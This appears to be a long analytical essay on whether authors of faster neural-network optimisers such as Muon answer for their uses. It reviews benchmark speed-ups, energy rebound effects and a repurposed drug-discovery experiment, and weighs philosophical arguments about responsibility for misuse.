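Seven of the 15 interns did not agree that the template suited their area. Researchers who worked on the drafts had already asked for questions specific to their fields, and several experts agreed with them. One expert had noticed that researchers stayed in their comfort zone and kept repeating commonplaces, which is harder to do when the question is specific. For medical work, an expert suggested asking what type of hospital the data came from and whether it was public or private. Others wanted people who train large language models to consider the environmental impact. The experts recommended starting with a general form and having a group of researchers from each area add to it, but Deng and colleagues had not done this in the version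 they tested.

These additions are harder to write for optimisation, because most of the experts' examples depend on knowing where people will use the research. Questions about the method itself would be more useful. The form could ask which training tasks the optimiser speeds up most, who runs those tasks now, how much computation it saves, and on which problems it fails without warning. An author could answer most of these from experiments already in the paper, and none requires guessing a forger's intentions. The answers would help other people estimate the benefits and harms.

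### Responsibility and limits on publication

Larger surveys have asked about responsibility in general terms. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint server arXiv. They analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024, about 4 per cent of those invited. Two thirds of respondents agreed that the creators of AI systems "should be held responsible" for the effects their systems have in the world.

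This is a surprisingly strong endorsement from the people who might have to answer for those impacts, but it may not extend to optimisers. A respondent who develops update rules could agree while thinking of the company that trains and sells a model, because the question did not mention general methods or the respondent's own work. O'Donovan and colleagues also expect that people interested in such questions were more likely to reply.

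When the same survey asked respondents to name their biggest worry about AI, nearly a quarter of the answers concerned what users do with it, including malicious, mistaken and uncritical use. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists answer for research and society answers for its uses. However, someone can worry most about users and still hold developers responsible, so the two results are compatible. Energy and the environment each came up in less than 2 per cent of answers, but the question asked for only one worry, so other respondents may also have been concerned about them.

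Most respondents also wanted advanced AI models to be open-source, which suggests little support for restricting what researchers release. In an earlier survey, conducted in 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked more directly about publication. They surveyed 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and reported the results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Twenty per cent strongly agreed and 39 per cent somewhat agreed that research institutions "should practice pre-publication review", meaning a strong norm or policy of seriously discussing the ethical implications before publishing.

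Researchers who support discussing publication do not necessarily support withholding results. In the same survey, 84 per cent said that researchers must share a high-level description of their methods every time, whereas only 22 per cent said this of a trained model. Many companies describe an image generator in a paper but keep the trained weights to themselves. Someone who develops an optimiser has no similar compromise, because a description of the update rule is usually all that a competent programmer needs to use it.

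## What has been measured about the effects of better optimisation

Authors who expect a faster optimiser to save energy and authors who fear it will help forgers assume much the same chain of events. The optimiser reaches a given loss sooner, so training costs less. People then train more or larger models, which eventually benefits or harms someone. Researchers have timed optimisers carefully, but they still disagree about how much the best ones save on large models. They have some evidence on how people respond to lower costs, mostly for using models rather than training them, and hardly any on how much an optimiser adds to a particular benefit or harm.

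### Timing optimisers on eight tasks

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results of AlgoPerf, a competition for training methods that work on many tasks. Ten teams submitted 18 entries. Each entry had to train eight networks on identical machines, and the organisers measured how long it took to reach a fixed score on data kept out of training. Teams could not change the networks, so any gain had to come from the training method.

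The organisers also controlled tuning, the search for good hyperparameters such as the step size. In the main division, each team had to choose one range of hyperparameters for all eight tasks. The organisers tried five combinations from that range on each task and kept the fastest result. They repeated this five times and took the median. They tested the baseline, a variant of Adam called NAdamW, under the same rules.

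The winner, Distributed Shampoo, took about 28 per cent less time on average than the baseline, according to the published runtimes, which is a speed-up of about 1.4 times. Like Muon, Shampoo treats a layer's weights as a grid instead of adjusting each one separately. In the second division, where entries had to run without any tuning by the user, only one beat the baseline, by about 8 per cent.

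Two of the eight tasks resemble those of the advertising firm and the hospital that share an update rule. Distributed Shampoo took about 31 per cent less time than the baseline to train a network that predicts clicks, and about 35 per cent less for one that reconstructs images from MRI scans, so the advertiser and the hospital would have gained almost equally. On other tasks the saving ranged from about 5 per cent, for a speech-recognition network, to 57 per cent, for a network that predicts the properties of molecules. On one image-recognition network, neither Distributed Shampoo nor the baseline reliably reached the target in time. The organisers counted both as finishing at the deadline, so the average depends partly on the deadline they chose.

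The eight tasks did not include a chatbot-style language model or a diffusion model, the type of network behind many current image generators. Kasimbeg and colleagues suggest adding such tasks. Without them, the competition offers no direct evidence about deepfakes, which NeurIPS and many authors use as their example of harm.

### Why claims of a twofold speed-up shrink

Papers on optimisers for language models often claim larger gains, usually over AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay). *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten optimisers with published speed-ups over AdamW. Eight of the papers reported a twofold speed-up, and one reported a threefold one.

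Wen and colleagues found that several of these papers had used a weak baseline. The papers took AdamW's settings from the GPT-3 recipe, which suited small models badly. Changing the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights, as large a gain as was claimed for most of the new optimisers.

Suppose training takes 200 hours using AdamW with a poor learning rate, 100 hours with a good one, and 77 hours using a carefully tuned new optimiser. A paper would report a speed-up of 2.6 if it used the poor learning rate for AdamW, but only 1.3 if it used the good one. Somebody who already tunes AdamW well would save only 23 hours by switching.

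Small tuning errors matter a lot because a language model's loss falls very slowly as computation increases. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, cite estimates that loss is proportional to computation raised to a power as close to zero as −0.05. At that exponent, a 2 per cent difference in loss corresponds to a difference of roughly 40 per cent in computation (2 ÷ 0.05). A baseline whose loss is only 2 per cent higher than it should be can therefore make a new optimiser look much faster than it is.

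To make a fairer comparison, Wen and colleagues tested eleven optimisers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. They tuned each optimiser separately, changing one hyperparameter at a time and keeping any change that clearly lowered the loss, until no further change helped. For AdamW, they searched over eight hyperparameters. They then compared how many tokens (fragments of text) each optimiser needed to reach the same loss. If AdamW needed 11 billion tokens and another optimiser needed 10 billion, the other optimiser's speed-up would be 1.1.

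Wen and colleagues found that no optimiser they tested was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The fastest, including Muon, all treated weights as grids. Their advantage shrank as the models grew, and at 1.2 billion weights they were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW. From fitted curves, the researchers predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW on a model with 7 billion weights, though that is nearly six times the size of the largest model they trained.

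Qiu and colleagues repeated much of this experiment and disagree about the effect of scale. They attribute the difference to how hyperparameters are adjusted as a network gets wider. Each output of a layer is a sum over all its inputs. If a layer has 1,000 inputs and one training step changes each input's contribution by 0.001 in the same direction, the output changes by 1. With 10,000 inputs, the same step changes the output by 10, which could make training unstable. The right correction to the learning rate depends on the optimiser. AdamW's learning rate should shrink in proportion to the width, whereas Muon's can stay the same in most layers because its update already accounts for the size of the grid. Applying AdamW's correction to Muon therefore makes Muon's steps too small on large models.

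Qiu and colleagues used separate corrections for each optimiser, also reduced weight decay as width increased, and found that Muon was about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at every model size they tried. When they scaled Muon's settings the way that suits AdamW, its speedup over AdamW fell below 1.1 times on the largest model, close to Wen and colleagues' result.

*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports the earliest of the main tests of Muon against AdamW, carried out mostly at the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

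| Test | Weights (billions) | How the researchers set hyperparameters | Muon's speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0.4 to 1.5 | Reused AdamW's learning rate and weight decay for Muon | About 2 |
| Wen and colleagues | 0.13 to 1.2 | Tuned each optimiser up to 0.52 billion, then extrapolated | 1.3 to 1.4, falling to about 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 0.19 to 1.4 | Tuned each optimiser at 0.19 billion, then applied a scaling formula | About 1.4 throughout |

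Qiu and colleagues' explanation for why Muon's advantage shrinks with scale is plausible. Wen and colleagues predicted the best hyperparameters for their 1.2-billion-weight models from smaller models, and the full search they describe to check those predictions was for AdamW. If the predictions were less accurate for Muon, its advantage would have seemed to shrink. But the experiments also differed in the amount of training data and in batch size, the number of examples used in each step, so hyperparameters may not be the whole explanation.

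The twofold figure is harder to explain. Wen and colleagues suspect that using the same hyperparameters for both optimisers favoured Muon. But Liu and colleagues at Moonshot say those hyperparameters were tuned for AdamW, which should have favoured AdamW if anything. Wen and colleagues also object that the Moonshot team judged the optimisers partway through training, when the ranking can still change. For models with about a billion weights, a speed-up of 1.1 to 1.4 times is the most defensible estimate.

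### Muon in the largest models

Companies have nevertheless used Muon or a variant for the much larger models that Kim and colleagues listed in the AMUSE paper. One of them, GLM-5, has 744 billion weights, according to the PyTorch project. The Moonshot team had earlier trained a model with 16 billion weights on 5.7 trillion tokens. They found that the original version of Muon lost its advantage as they scaled up training, because some weights became too large. Adding weight decay solved the problem.

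These models show that Muon works at very large scale and that companies think it is worth using, but not how much it saved. To measure the saving, a company would have to train the same model again with a well-tuned AdamW, which would cost far more than most would spend on a comparison.

A saving in tokens also overstates the saving in time, since Muon does more work at each step. *Dion* (2025), which proposes a related optimiser, discusses an estimate that this extra work should add only 0.5 per cent to the computation for a model with 405 billion weights. It warns that existing software repeats some of the work on several machines, so the real overhead is higher. NVIDIA, which sells the processors, reports that each processor did about 2 per cent less work per second on the model itself with Muon than with AdamW when training Kimi K2, and about 4 per cent less when training a smaller model.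 With a 2 per cent loss, a speed-up of 1.4 in tokens would become about 1.37 in time. This overhead is small, but it would remove a noticeable part of the gain from a speed-up of 1.1.

### How much of AI's progress comes from optimisers

The AdaBelief paper predicted that a better optimiser would boost the development of deep learning. A speed-up of 1.1 to 1.4 times is useful, but it is small compared with the fall in the computation needed to train a good language model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 models from 2012 to 2023, that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. The 95 per cent interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a yearly improvement of between 1.8-fold and more than sixfold.

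*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a different method, with similarly wide margins. It estimates yearly gains by comparing models with members of one family, such as Meta's Llama 2. Using Llama 2, it puts the gain at about fourfold a year, with an interval from one (no gain) to ten.

Neither estimate separates the effect of optimisers from the effects of better network designs, better data and other changes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to separate some of these causes. They replaced one component of a small Transformer at a time and measured how much this changed the computation needed to reach the same loss. The choice of optimiser made a difference of less than a factor of two, which was larger than the effect of most other components.

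A modern network was measured to need 7.9 times less computation than an LSTM, the design that preceded the Transformer, whereas multiplying the separate gains gave a prediction of 21.7 times less. Two improvements can remove the same inefficiency, so multiplying a new optimiser's speed-up by all the earlier ones will probably exaggerate the total.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most progress to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, two changes whose benefits grow with scale. Extrapolating to the computation typical of notable models in 2023, they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, where two doublings count twice as much as one, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the total. Even a twofold gain from optimisers would account for only about 8.5 per cent.

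These shares are very uncertain. The models in the scaling experiments had fewer than 30 million weights, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to about a million times the computation at which their fitted curves begin. Raising or lowering their estimate of the gap between the LSTM and Transformer curves by a quarter gives totals between 485-fold and 35,860-fold, even if the curves still match the measurements at the small end. A less cautious way of making the same change gives totals between 17-fold and more than two million-fold.

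The small share may also understate the value of optimisers. In the scaling test, Gundlach and colleagues compared AdamW with SGD, the plain gradient step plus momentum, and found little difference in how the two improved with scale, but they found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer with SGD at batch sizes above 128. Large batches let many processors share the work of each step. An optimiser that works with large batches can shorten training or make a large model practical without reducing the total computation, and their measure does not capture that benefit. Their study also ends in 2023, before Muon was introduced.

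*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for the large-scale gains. Developers may have found methods that work best with a lot of computation because they were adding computation and looking for ways to use it. Researchers with smaller budgets might have found different methods. If so, past progress is weak evidence of what an optimiser designed for a hospital or a university could achieve.

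For the companies training the largest models, additional computing has mattered more than shared improvements in method. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that improvements available to all developers raised efficiency 7.5-fold, while the computation used by leading models grew nearly 5,000-fold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a 1.4-fold speed-up equals about two and a half months of growth in computing, and a 1.1-fold speed-up equals about three weeks. A small laboratory with a fixed budget can't get the same gain by waiting for its computing to grow, so a better optimiser could matter more there.

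### Energy and the rebound effect

Many authors say that faster training will save energy. Even if it saves energy on a single run, its effect on total energy use depends on the rebound effect, in which people use more of something when it becomes cheaper, offsetting part or all of the saving. In 1865, William Stanley Jevons described an extreme case, in which more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

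*Expert Assessment* (2025), drawing on work by Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, separates direct from indirect rebound. Rebound is direct when cheaper training leads a company to train more models, and indirect when the company spends the savings on something else that uses energy. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) points out that direct rebound requires demand that responds to price.

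A short calculation shows how strongly demand has to respond. Suppose a new method makes training s times as fast, and both the cost and the energy of a run fall to 1/s of what they were. Economists describe the response to price with an elasticity, e. If e is constant, the amount of training people want is proportional to the price raised to the power −e. Therefore:

amount of training = old amount × s^e

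energy per run = old energy per run × 1/s

total energy = old total × s^(e − 1)

If s is 1.25 and e is 1.5, total energy is multiplied by 1.25^0.5, a rise of about 12 per cent. If e is 0.5, it is multiplied by 1.25^(−0.5), a fall of about 11 per cent. The same formula gives these results for the range of speed-ups found in tests of Muon:

| Speed-up (s) | e = 0 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
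| 1.1 | −9% | −5% | 0% | +5% |
| 1.25 | −20% | −11% | 0% | +12% |
| 1.4 | −29% | −15% | 0% | +18% |

Multiplying the saving per run by the number of runs corresponds to the e = 0 column, where people train no more than before. When the elasticity e is above 1, a better optimiser increases energy use, and the better it is, the larger the increase.

The most doubtful assumption is that cost falls in proportion to training time. Companies also pay for staff and data, which a faster optimiser does not make cheaper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes a calculation in which computing makes up about two thirds of spending on AI research. With that share, a speed-up of 1.25 times would reduce total cost by 13 per cent instead of 20. If the elasticity of demand were 1.5, demand would then rise by 24 per cent, and total energy use would fall by about 1 per cent instead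 of rising by 12.

The formula also assumes that everybody adopts the method and that the supply of computing can adjust. If companies are already running every processor they can buy, a faster optimiser will let them complete more training on the same machines, but it will not change their energy use much in the short run.

The best available estimate of elasticity is for language model use. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models and pay by the token. They compared daily changes in the prices that different providers charged for the same model, and estimated a short-run elasticity just above 1. A provider that cuts its price takes some customers from its competitors, so use across the whole market must respond less. They conclude that lower prices are unlikely to raise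 total spending on tokens in the short run.

This is some evidence against a very large rebound, but it is weak evidence about training. A developer who sends more requests this week because they are cheaper is making a much smaller decision than a company that plans a larger model for next year. People may also respond more strongly over several years, as they invent new uses. Demirer and colleagues caution that they could not completely separate the effect of price on demand from the effect of demand on price.

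Their data also contain a subtler rebound. The price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, but the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly the same because many moved to better models. Companies could likewise respond to cheaper training by training a more capable model for the same money.

Others see signs of a strong rebound. Fortune (2026) reports that the price of a token has fallen by more than 90 per cent since 2023, while spending on language models has doubled since late 2025. The economist Torsten Slok calls this an example of the Jevons paradox. But models also improved over this period and companies found new uses for them, so spending might have risen even if prices had not fallen. The two figures also cover different periods.

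*The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) notes that Google reported a 33-fold fall in the energy used by a typical prompt to its Gemini assistant in one year, while also warning that growing energy demand from AI could make its emissions harder to reduce. Greater efficiency evidently did not stop demand from growing, but Google's figures don't show how much of that growth it caused.

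*Expert Assessment* concludes that companies systematically reinvest efficiency gains and that the net effect on the environment is negative. Both may well be true of AI as a whole. The first fits the training of the largest models, whose developers have used far more computation each year despite better methods. But without an elasticity for training, nobody can say whether a particular optimiser will raise or lower total energy use. An author can reasonably report the energy saved per run, preferably measured with a power meter, and leave open whether total use will rise or fall.

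Developing and testing optimisers also uses energy. The AlgoPerf organisers used about 49,000 hours on machines with eight processors each, or roughly 394,000 processor-hours, to score the entries. A new optimiser would quickly save more computing time than this if it were widely used, but not if nobody adopted it. Impact statements that predict savings rarely mention the energy used in development and testing.

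### A search for safe drugs, turned round

The clearest demonstration of how optimisation can be misused comes from drug discovery. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes an experiment by Urbina and co-authors at the drug company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, done for a talk at an arms-control conference. The company's software searched for promising new molecules and penalised those it predicted to be toxic. The researchers changed the penalty into a reward. Within hours, the software had generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, though nobody made any of them.

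The experiment illustrates the neutrality of a search procedure. The procedure searches for high scores, and it worked just as well after the researchers reversed what one part of the score rewarded. The change took very little effort and didn't require a new optimiser.

It also shows how little the optimiser could have done alone. Even the best optimiser would have needed a model that predicted toxicity to rank the molecules, and that model needed data from earlier research. The search also needed a way to propose plausible molecules and a person who wanted dangerous ones. The company could probably have replaced the search procedure with another general one, but the toxicity model and its data were specific to chemistry.

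A better optimiser might have shortened the training of the toxicity model, and the AlgoPerf result for molecules suggests that such savings can be large. It might also have found high-scoring molecules in fewer attempts. But the search took only hours, so speeding it up would have made very little difference. Someone who intended harm would still have had to make a substance and find out whether the prediction was right. That work takes much longer, and the optimiser does not help with it.

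This is an argument about one case, not a measurement. The published account does not compare search methods, so it cannot show how much worse an older one would have done. Researchers could test this safely by replacing toxicity with a harmless property, such as colour, and comparing several optimisers with the same data and model. If all of them found similar molecules in similar times, that would be good evidence that a new optimiser contributes little to this type of misuse. The result could differ for problems where each attempt takes a lot of time or money, because a method that needs fewer attempts is more useful there.

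The researchers at the company had worked on drugs for decades and said that misuse had never occurred to them. They also said that considering it was "not even required for machine learning research", which was too sweeping because NeurIPS had been asking about negative impacts since 2020. They recommended adding broader impact statements to funding applications. They also recommended offering models through a controlled online service instead of releasing them freely, though controlled access suits a toxicity model better than an optimiser's update rule.

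### From a trained model to a person's life

The benefits of faster optimisers are no easier to trace than the harms. Suppose the hospital group spends two years on its tumour detector, and the final training run takes ten days. A speed-up of 1.4 saves about three days. If doctors and regulators need most of the two years to test the detector, patients will get it only slightly sooner. The group might instead use the saved time to try 40 per cent more designs, and one of these might find tumours that the others miss. That would be a much larger benefit, but it depends on how the group works and whether its designs were the main limitation.

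A lower loss does not guarantee that a model will perform better on tasks. Wen and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion weights and found that Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW, but the two models averaged almost the same score on ten tests of language and reasoning, 67.0 for Muon and 67.2 for AdamW.

The usual argument about misuse has a similar gap. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* warns that efficiency makes existing abilities cheaper for everyone, including malicious users, though not necessarily the most advanced abilities. The fall in price is well documented, but its effect on the number of frauds or forgeries is an assumption, and that effect could be small if forgers spend most of their time finding victims.

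Researchers could test some of these assumptions by giving similar teams the same budget and problem but different optimisers, then comparing the finished systems after several months. They could also survey laboratories before and after adopting Muon to find out whether they trained more models, trained larger ones or spent less. Both studies would observe what people did with an existing optimiser, so neither would require predicting what people will do with a new one.

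## Arguments about who answers for the uses of a general method

People could know every use of a new optimiser and still disagree about whether its author should answer for those uses. Authors and interviewees have given five main reasons why the author should not, and most of them contain some truth. Answering for a use can mean taking the blame for it, or only having to discuss it in the paper. Conferences ask authors for the discussion, so a reason that clears them of blame may not justify leaving it out.

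### The user chooses the application

The researchers behind AdaBelief and AMUSE wrote that an optimiser's impact depends on its application. As an argument about responsibility, this becomes:

1. An optimiser does not determine what people train with it.
2. Somebody else freely chooses each use.
3. Only the person who freely chooses a use answers for it.
4. Therefore, the optimiser's author answers for none of its uses.

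The first two steps hold for almost any optimiser, but the third is doubtful. Suppose a decorator leaves a client's front door unlocked while out buying paint, and a thief takes the jewellery. The thief chose freely and is guilty of theft, but the client can reasonably blame the decorator too, because people lock doors to keep thieves out. More than one person can be responsible for the same loss, including someone who could foresee another person's choice and made it easier.

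In the author's defence, the decorator had agreed to look after a particular house and could easily have locked it. An optimiser's author has made no such agreement with a forger's victims and can't stop the forger from using the method, since anyone who can read the update rule can use it. A company that runs an image generator can refuse requests for pictures of real people, so it makes sense to expect more precautions from the company than from the author.

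The argument that users freely choose how to apply a method is a good defence against blame for misuse. It is a much weaker excuse for not mentioning a foreseeable use, which takes only one sentence. The argument also applies to benefits. If the author has no part in forgeries because the forger chose to make them, then the author also has no part in finding tumours when a hospital chooses to use the method for that, and the paper should not claim credit for it.

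Prunkl and colleagues warn that asking every author for a statement on the effects of their work may suggest that individual technical researchers are best placed to judge those effects, even though reducing harm takes many people with different knowledge.

### An improvement on what people can already do

Another argument is that a new optimiser adds no harm that needs discussing, because people could already train the same models with older ones. The new optimiser only lets them do it sooner or for less money.

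A faster optimiser can let more groups afford to train a model that was already technically possible. Imagine twenty groups that want to train the same kind of model, with budgets of $10,000, $20,000 and so on up to $200,000. If training costs $100,000, eleven of them can afford it. An optimiser that is 1.25 times as fast cuts the cost to $80,000, so two more can afford it. Whether this does good or harm depends on whether the groups are, for example, hospitals or gangs of fraudsters.

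Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) make a similar point about misuse in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They wrote after OpenAI had held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. They accept that a government that runs disinformation campaigns might have been able to build such a model by itself, but they object to judging a publication by its effect on the most capable wrongdoers, since many others have less talent and computing power.

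However, if the computation needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, as estimated, a speed-up of 1.25 brings the two extra groups under the threshold less than three months earlier than they would have reached it anyway. An author could fairly say that the paper changes when these groups can act more than whether they can. But better optimisers account for part of the general fall in required computation, so papers like this one contribute to the trend that makes each of them look unimportant.

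### Someone else would have published it soon

Several groups often work on similar optimisers at once. An author may argue that if a rival would have published the same update rule anyway, its uses would have been the same. On this view, people answer only for the difference they make, so the author has nothing to answer for.

A paper's counterfactual contribution is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. The philosopher Derek Parfit gives a good reason to care about it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, flood water has trapped a hundred miners, and the weight of four people on a platform would be just enough to raise them. A rescuer could be one of the four, but somebody else is ready to take that place, and the rescuer could instead save ten other people single-handedly. Joining the four would save nobody, because the miners will get out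 either way, so the rescuer should save the ten. Dividing the credit equally among the four would wrongly count joining them as saving 25 lives.

Publishing a new optimiser first usually has some effect even if a rival would have published the same method, because the rival would have done so later. Suppose the method's good and bad effects add up to a net benefit of 4 units a year. If the rival would have published six months later, publishing first adds 2 units of benefit. If the method is harmful on balance, publishing first adds half a year of net harm.

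Nobody knows in advance how long withholding a method would delay its publication. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that someone else would publish it in six months, and a 20 per cent chance that nobody would for five years. The expected delay is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.4 years, and one year of that comes from the unlikely case. An author who writes that someone else would have published it soon leaves out that case.

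Publishing a method earlier can also mean that it arrives before the defences against its misuse. If a cheaper way to train voice-cloning models arrives six months before banks can recognise cloned voices, criminals have six months to use it unopposed, which they may not have had if it had arrived after the banks were ready.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse. They want researchers to disregard the likelihood that another group will publish, and to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They respond the same way to the claim that a paper adds only a little to existing work. If ten groups each publish because the other nine would, each may be right that its own contribution is small, but nobody decides whether publishing is a good idea. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies as being in a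 similar position. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, even though all of them would prefer that everyone stopped.

Parfit's example of the miners shows how to estimate what one act changes, whereas Shevlane and Dafoe propose a rule for a whole field, so an author can use both. A field-wide rule against publishing optimisers is not obviously right, because it would deprive the hospitals of them as well as the forgers. A rule that authors should mention foreseeable harms has far smaller drawbacks, and the likelihood that a rival would publish the same method is no objection to it.

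Shevlane and Dafoe allow for one kind of counterfactual, whether wrongdoers would have discovered the method themselves. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 to show how easily a malicious group could do so. But far more people can rebuild a model from a paper than could have had the original idea. This is probably true of optimisers too, since an afternoon can be enough to copy an update rule that its inventors took months to find.

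### A share too small to matter

Thousands of papers contribute to what people can do with machine learning, so any one optimiser's share in a particular fraud is too small for the victim to notice. An author might conclude that an effect nobody can notice does not need discussing.

In Parfit's well-known counterexample, a thousand torturers each press a button, and each press raises the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. Together the presses cause severe pain. Each torturer can truthfully say that no victim would notice if that torturer alone stopped, but all of them are plainly acting wrongly. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if nobody can detect the harm it does alone.

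Unlike Parfit's torturers, optimiser authors also do good through their work. In another of his cases, a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart, which carries it to a thousand wounded men in the desert. Each pint gives each man only a thousandth of a pint more to drink, but it would be absurd to call it worthless. Tiny benefits count in the same way as tiny harms. An optimiser that saves 100,000 people an hour of waiting each saves more than fifty years of full-time work in total, even though no single user gains much. An author who calls the harm negligible because it is spread across many people has to say the same of the benefit, which is usually the reason for publishing.

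Some effects occur only once a threshold is crossed. For example, a harmful model might become affordable only after a hundred small improvements, so that just one of them triggers the harm. An author who cannot tell which one it will be should still expect their own improvement to cause, on average, a hundredth of the harm.

None of this requires each paper to discuss the future of fraud at length. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging the family of methods that a paper belongs to, and Prunkl and colleagues suggest that authors cite good impact statements by others. Somebody could therefore assess the effects of more efficient training once, in detail. Each new paper could cite that assessment and add how much its own method saves, which is what its authors know best.

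### Effects that nobody can foresee

The remaining argument is that authors can't discuss effects they are unable to predict. Prunkl and colleagues accept its main premise, that the later uses of foundational research are notoriously hard to foresee, especially when one technique has many applications. They note that even specialists in social effects struggle. When a British funding body asked nanoscience researchers to list the risks of their proposed projects, most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. None addressed future effects on society, and in interviews they described feeling "out of their depth".

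But someone who publishes a faster optimiser can expect training to become cheaper and some people to do more of it, even without knowing which forgers or hospitals will use the method. Similarly, a city that halves its bus fares can be fairly sure that more people will take the bus, though it cannot predict who they will be or where they will go.

Predictions also go wrong when people rely on the details of one paper rather than the direction of the research. One objection to OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 was that nobody could easily steer what it wrote, which made it a poor tool for automated disinformation. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that later research had already begun to remove this weakness.

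A narrower version of the argument still holds. An author can foresee that both good and harmful uses will increase without knowing whether the good uses will increase more. A city that makes its buses cheaper has a similar problem if both commuters and pickpockets ride them more often.

### Weighing the uses in numbers

Suppose that all present uses of machine learning produce a benefit of 100 and a harm of 20, so the net benefit is 80. These numbers are invented, and a new optimiser could change them in several ways:

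| Effect of the optimiser | Benefit | Harm | Net | Change in net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Both rise by 5% | 105 | 21 | 84 | +4 |
| Benefit rises by 5%, harm by 10% | 105 | 22 | 83 | +3 |
| Benefit rises by 5%, harm by 30% | 105 | 26 | 79 | −1 |

When benefit and harm rise by the same percentage, the world gains, because benefit was larger to begin with. Many authors seem to assume something like this when they write that a general method helps everyone equally. The last row shows how the conclusion can fail. Harmful uses must respond much more strongly than good ones, since a 10 per cent rise in harm still leaves a gain of 3.

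If B is the present benefit, H the present harm, and b and h the fractions by which they rise, then:

change in net = b × B − h × H

The change is negative when h ÷ b is greater than B ÷ H. With a benefit of 100 and a harm of 20, harm has to rise more than five times as fast as benefit before the optimiser does net damage. The threshold depends heavily on how much harm there is to begin with. If benefit rises by 5 per cent, these are the rises in harm that would cancel it out:

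| Present harm (benefit = 100) | Rise in harm that cancels a 5% rise in benefit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 10% |
| 100 | 5% |
| 200 | 2.5% |

Two people can agree about everything an optimiser does and still disagree about whether it is good, because they disagree about the world in which it will be used. Someone who thinks machine learning already does more harm than good should oppose a method that increases both by the same proportion.

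The sum also does not show who gains and who loses. A pensioner who loses their savings to a voice-cloning scam is not compensated by more efficient click prediction. A reader who thinks serious harms to a few people matter more than small gains for many can weight harm more heavily, which has the same effect as moving down the table.

Impact statements rarely address how strongly each kind of use would respond. A new method changes only b and h, but an author who writes that a method has both good and harmful applications has identified B and H without considering b and h.

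### When harmful uses would respond more strongly

The responses differ partly because computing makes up a different share of each activity's total cost. An optimiser that is 1.25 times as fast cuts computing costs by 20 per cent. This lowers the total cost of an activity by 10 per cent if computing makes up half of it, but by only 1 per cent if computing makes up a twentieth. With an elasticity of 1.5 in both cases, the first activity grows by about 17 per cent and the second by about 1.5 per cent.

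The optimiser changes the net benefit by about −2 if the harmful uses are the ones that depend heavily on computing, and by about +17 if the good uses are. It isn't obvious which case is more realistic, because hospitals spend much of their time and money on testing, and fraudsters may spend most of theirs on finding victims. An author could still ask which uses are limited mainly by the cost of training, which is much easier to answer than what a forger will do next.

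In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, publication helps attackers if they would not have obtained the knowledge otherwise, can understand and apply it, and need little else to do harm. It helps defenders under similar conditions, if a good defence also exists and can spread without great expense. Software flaws are often easy to defend against, because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and send it out automatically. Mechanical locks are harder to fix. When a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system.

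Shevlane and Dafoe think that misuse of AI is often hard to prevent, like the exploitation of flaws in physical locks, because it takes advantage of social habits. They cite criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and a software update can't change that. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They do not weigh this against other benefits such as economic growth and better lives, which make up most of a general optimiser's benefits.

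Shevlane and Dafoe's framework gives a mixed result for optimisers. An update rule is far from sufficient for an attack, since the attacker still needs data, computing power and a plan, but it is easy to apply once someone has added it to a standard software library. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to help most those people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves. For an optimiser, that zone contains nearly everyone who trains models, whatever their intentions. The least skilled fraudsters fall outside it because they use models that others have trained, so an optimiser helps them only if it leads somebody to release a better model.

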